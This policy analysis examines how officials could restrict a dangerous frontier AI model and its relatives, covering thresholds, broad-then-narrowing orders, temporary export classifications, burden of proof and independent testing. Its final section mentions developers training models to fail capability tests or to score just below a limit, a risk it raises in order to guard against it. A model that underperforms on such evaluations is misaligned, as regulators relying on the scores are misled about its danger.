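Suppose that in the first week officials put the chance of danger at 99% for the flagship, 95% for the compressed copy, 90% for the heavy fine-tune, 50% for the mid-size sibling, 30% for the guarded version, 25% for the legal fine-tune, 20% for the small sibling and 12% for the previous generation. With a threshold of 10%, they should restrict all eight, but with a threshold of 75%, only the first three. That would spare the mid-size sibling, which later tests would show to be dangerous.

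B and H also differ between relatives. The previous generation may have millions of customers, and attackers have already had time to use it, so restricting it would disrupt many users and prevent little harm. An unfiltered, compressed copy of the flagship has few legitimate users who could not use the guarded version instead. Officials could therefore reasonably apply a high threshold to the previous generation and a low one to the compressed copy at the same time.

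The length of a restriction matters too. Suppose restricting a harmless sibling costs its users $5 million a day, and sparing a dangerous one would cause $500 million of harm, nearly all in the first few days. For a two-week restriction, B is $70 million and the threshold is 70 ÷ 570, or about 12%. For a six-month restriction, B is about $900 million and the threshold is 900 ÷ 1,400, or about 64%. A broad order can therefore be justified for two weeks but not as a lasting policy, even if officials learn nothing new.

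This argument depends on the harm coming early. That may happen if people are about to download a model's weights, which nobody can recall, or if attackers can act before defenders have repaired their software. If the harm would accumulate as steadily as the lost benefit, a longer order would not raise the threshold. Starting with a broad restriction could still make sense, because tests may soon show which relatives are harmless. In the example, testing might lower the small sibling's chance of being dangerous from 20% to 3%, which is below even the 10% threshold for restricting it.

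Officials can abuse this reasoning because they choose the numbers. The public will probably blame them for an attack that used a model they left unrestricted, while few people will notice the medical software that nobody built because a harmless model was unavailable. Officials therefore have reason to exaggerate H and delay the tests that would lower p. A broad emergency order is much easier to defend if it requires officials to narrow it.

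### A design that starts broad and narrows

Such an order could work as follows:

1. It names the flagship and the danger it is meant to address. It presumes that every model built on the flagship's weights is covered, along with the developer's other models of the same generation.
2. It lists exclusions that apply from the first day, including one for hosted fine-tunes whose hosts block the dangerous requests and let officials inspect their records.
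3. Anyone affected can apply to have a model removed by submitting test results. A model removed because of its safeguards is covered again if they fail.
4. Officials must decide each application within 30 days.
5. The whole order expires after six months unless officials publish their reasons for renewing it.

The presumption covers seven models in the invented family, all except the previous generation. The exclusion immediately removes the legal fine-tune, leaving six models under the order, two of them harmless. The small sibling comes off the list once its developer shows that it scores 25, and the guarded version comes off when its safeguards pass a new test. The order then covers only the four dangerous models, which it has covered throughout. If the safeguards fail later, officials must find out quickly, because the guarded version and the legal fine-tune will remain available until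 officials learn of the failure.

Like the "specially designed" test in export law, this approach starts broad and then defines exceptions, although most of the exceptions here depend on evidence about the model and not on its developer's intentions. All five parts have serious drawbacks.

Under the presumption, people lose working products before anyone has shown that those products are dangerous. The small sibling may well have more users than the flagship because it is cheaper, and after a month without it they could switch to a competitor permanently. Officials could limit the damage by stopping only new sales of separately trained siblings and letting existing customers keep using them. That would be riskier if attackers already had accounts, and it would not affect models whose weights people had already downloaded.

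**Listed exclusions** can exempt the models that officials most need to restrict. In August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, reported that a new federal framework for vetting advanced models' cyber risks would not apply to open-weight models. Three anonymous sources said it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models were generally less capable, and a voluntary American process has little influence over Chinese developers. But if the compressed copy's weights were public, a restriction with the same exclusion would not cover it despite its score of 78, and officials could never recall it.

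An exclusion is safer when it is based on the danger the restriction addresses. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for some exports of advanced chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves out commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because they do not pose the same security threat. Under a similar principle for models, permission to use some weights would automatically cover the same weights behind stronger safeguards. This would have prevented the result of the June 26 letter, which let approved organisations use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5.

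**Removal on test evidence** is only as reliable as the tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that tests for dangerous capabilities do not address unknown ways a model might fail, so it would not use them as the main trigger for a pause in AI development. The warning matters less here because the order names one danger and testers know what to look for. Like the encryption exclusion known as Note 4, a removal should be narrow, applying only to the danger that officials tested for.

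A deadline means little unless the order says what happens when officials miss it. If the restriction lapses by default, a dangerous model may be released because officials were too busy to review it, but if the restriction continues, officials can ignore the deadline. A sensible compromise would depend on whether a mistake could be reversed. A model on its developer's servers could return after 30 days, since officials could have it switched off again, while unpublished weights would stay private until officials had decided.

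**An expiry date** ends a restriction whether or not the danger has passed, and officials may renew the restriction so routinely that it becomes permanent. Even so, the untested relatives of fentanyl show the harm a ban can do when it has neither an end date nor a quick way out. If officials had to publish their reasons for each renewal, courts and legislators could at least examine them.

### A temporary export classification with published limits

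American export law already has a category that expires by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the 0Y521 classifications for items that should be controlled but do not yet fit anywhere on the control list. If the Departments of Defense and State agree, the Commerce Department can add an item because it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. Exporting the item to any country except Canada then requires a licence.

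The classification lasts for one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed an international control on the item. The under secretary who runs BIS can extend it further on national security or foreign policy grounds, and must publish each extension.

Mayer Brown proposed published technical limits as an alternative to the June letters. Those limits would go into this category and apply to every developer. The category's rules allow this because the Bureau of Industry and Security may describe an item by model number or more broadly, without tying the description to one company.

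For example, a 0Y521 control could cover any model that scores above a stated level on cyber tests with its safeguards off, except while the model runs behind safeguards that have passed a government test. This control would catch the four dangerous models in the invented family and, unlike the family-based rules, an equally capable model from an unrelated developer.

In January 2020, BIS used the category to control certain AI-related software for analysing satellite images and other geographic data. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* describes the scope as software specially designed to train one type of neural network to automate that analysis. The control defined the software by its technique and use, regardless of who had made it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022)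 extended the control a second time, for a total of three years.

Several companies and trade groups commented on the 0Y521 proposal before it took effect. Some thought three years was too long, but BIS made even longer extensions possible. Another commenter called the standard of a "significant" advantage too subjective. BIS agreed that the standard needed some interpretation but said it was meant to set a high bar. The rule excludes 0Y521 classifications from the bureau's ordinary appeals process, so a developer that thought its model was misclassified could comment but not appeal.

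The biggest problem for AI models is that a new classification would not settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. If remote use is not an export, a 0Y521 control would stop a developer from sending the weights abroad but still let foreign customers use the model on American servers. Congress would have to close that gap. Issuing a control also takes longer than sending a letter, because three departments must agree and BIS must publish a rule. In an emergency, officials could use a short-lived letter and replace it with a published control a few weeks later.

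### Who has to prove what?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat a licensing system for AI models. If the First Amendment protects a model or its outputs, such a system could be a restraint on speech. It would then generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. These safeguards might be unnecessary if a court found that the system regulated only how people release models, not the content of their outputs. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights but does protect text that people use models to produce.

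Over-inclusion could also become a legal problem. If a court treated a restriction as aimed at particular content, the government would have to show that it had tailored the rule narrowly to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court doesn't demand perfect tailoring. A presumption that officials must soon confirm with tests would probably be easier to defend than a permanent ban on an untested model family.

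Toh and Jain would put more of the burden on developers. In their system of access tiers, a regulator could place a model in the next stricter tier until its developer provides evidence that it is safe. This prevents developers from benefiting by withholding test results. But it would be hard on the maker of the legal fine-tune, who could have to spend far more on testing than on training.

Chip export controls already use a presumption that companies can overcome. Under BIS's rules, factories must presume that certain advanced chips belong in a controlled class unless they can show otherwise in one of several approved ways. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau narrowed those options in November 2026 for chips from designers that it has not approved or authorised. A government can therefore tighten a presumption without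 banning the whole class, but a company may build its business on one of these options and later lose it.

The burden of proof could depend on how a related model was made. Anyone offering a model built on the flagship's weights would have to show that it is safe, since it almost certainly inherited the flagship's abilities. For a separately trained sibling, the developer would have to hand over its test results and give officials access, and after 30 days the government would have to prove that the sibling is dangerous. A hosting company could apply once on behalf of every fine-tune behind the same filters, which would spare small firms the cost of separate tests. A weakness in those filters would affect all the fine-tunes, so officials would need to test the filters more thoroughly.

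### Who should run the tests?

Developers know their models best and can test them fastest, but they want the restriction lifted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June 2 executive order has the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

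The organisation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models instead. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money because their agreements restrict outside work. They also have secure facilities and staff who have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the relevant agencies. Government officials would still make the final decision.

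Under the proposal, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate these centres. The centres would therefore be more independent of developers than of the government, which is a weakness when the Pentagon is fighting the restricted company in court. A developer should be able to request a second assessment from outside the department, for example from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. The extra step also takes time, as the Federation acknowledges, so it suits a disputed removal better than the first days of an emergency.

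### Capability that is already available elsewhere

A restriction achieves less if attackers can get the same help from another model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide what to control. An incremental-risk approach restricts a model if it materially adds to what an adversary can already do. A capability-based approach restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if comparable models are widely available. It could cover nearly every frontier model.

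The decision rule can account for the availability of other models if H includes only the harm that sparing the model would add. Suppose again that H, the harm from sparing a dangerous model, would be nine times B, the benefit lost by restricting a harmless one, so the threshold is 10%. If attackers could do 80% of that harm with an unrestricted rival, sparing the model would add only the other 20%. H would then fall to 1.8 times B, and the threshold would rise to 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 36%.

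The main reason for caution, as Hoefer points out, is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. A government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. The availability of similar models can also become a self-reinforcing excuse, because each dangerous release makes the next one look harmless by comparison. To limit this, officials could count only models that people can use now. They could also compare how much skill and effort an attacker needs with each, since a model that needs expert guidance is a poor substitute for one that a beginner can use.

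A moving definition of the frontier would do some of this automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model that stopped improving would eventually leave the class. This works for deciding whom to audit, but it would be a mistake in a ban, because the flagship would be just as good at hacking a year later, and defenders might still not have repaired the systems it can attack.

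Hoefer also doubts that agencies know enough to judge what each model adds, since they would need to follow what is available around the world. Testing for a sensitive ability is easier, and he expects this to push officials towards broader controls. CAISI already has experience of testing models without their safeguards, but he argues that a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions is missing.

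### Publishing the limits without publishing the tests

Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, because the NSA's criteria are classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's criteria, which are public. The White House finished its framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still not public. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* said it was still unclear which models the framework covers. A small firm that cannot read the reported exemption for open-weight models therefore gets little help from it.

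Keeping the rules secret also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the companies that have read the rules are large, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A developer that knows the limit can keep a mid-size model just below it, while one that doesn't may delay a harmless release or publish a model that officials would have wanted to hold back.

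Attackers could learn from detailed test questions which skills are most valuable, and developers could use them to train their models to fail. This is a stronger reason to hide the questions than to hide the limits. The government could publish the dangers it tests for, the score that triggers a restriction, whether safeguards are on during testing, and how to apply for removal. It could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, as examiners do. Developers might still aim to score just below the limit, so officials would need to retest some models with new questions.

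Secret criteria also make abuse harder to detect. Conner warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, that a president could approve one company's model and block a competitor's without telling the public why. He accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure, allow court challenges and perhaps give itself a way to overrule the decision. Court review could slow an emergency order, so a short restriction could stay in force while judges hear the case. Officials could renew it only after the judges had seen the evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary.
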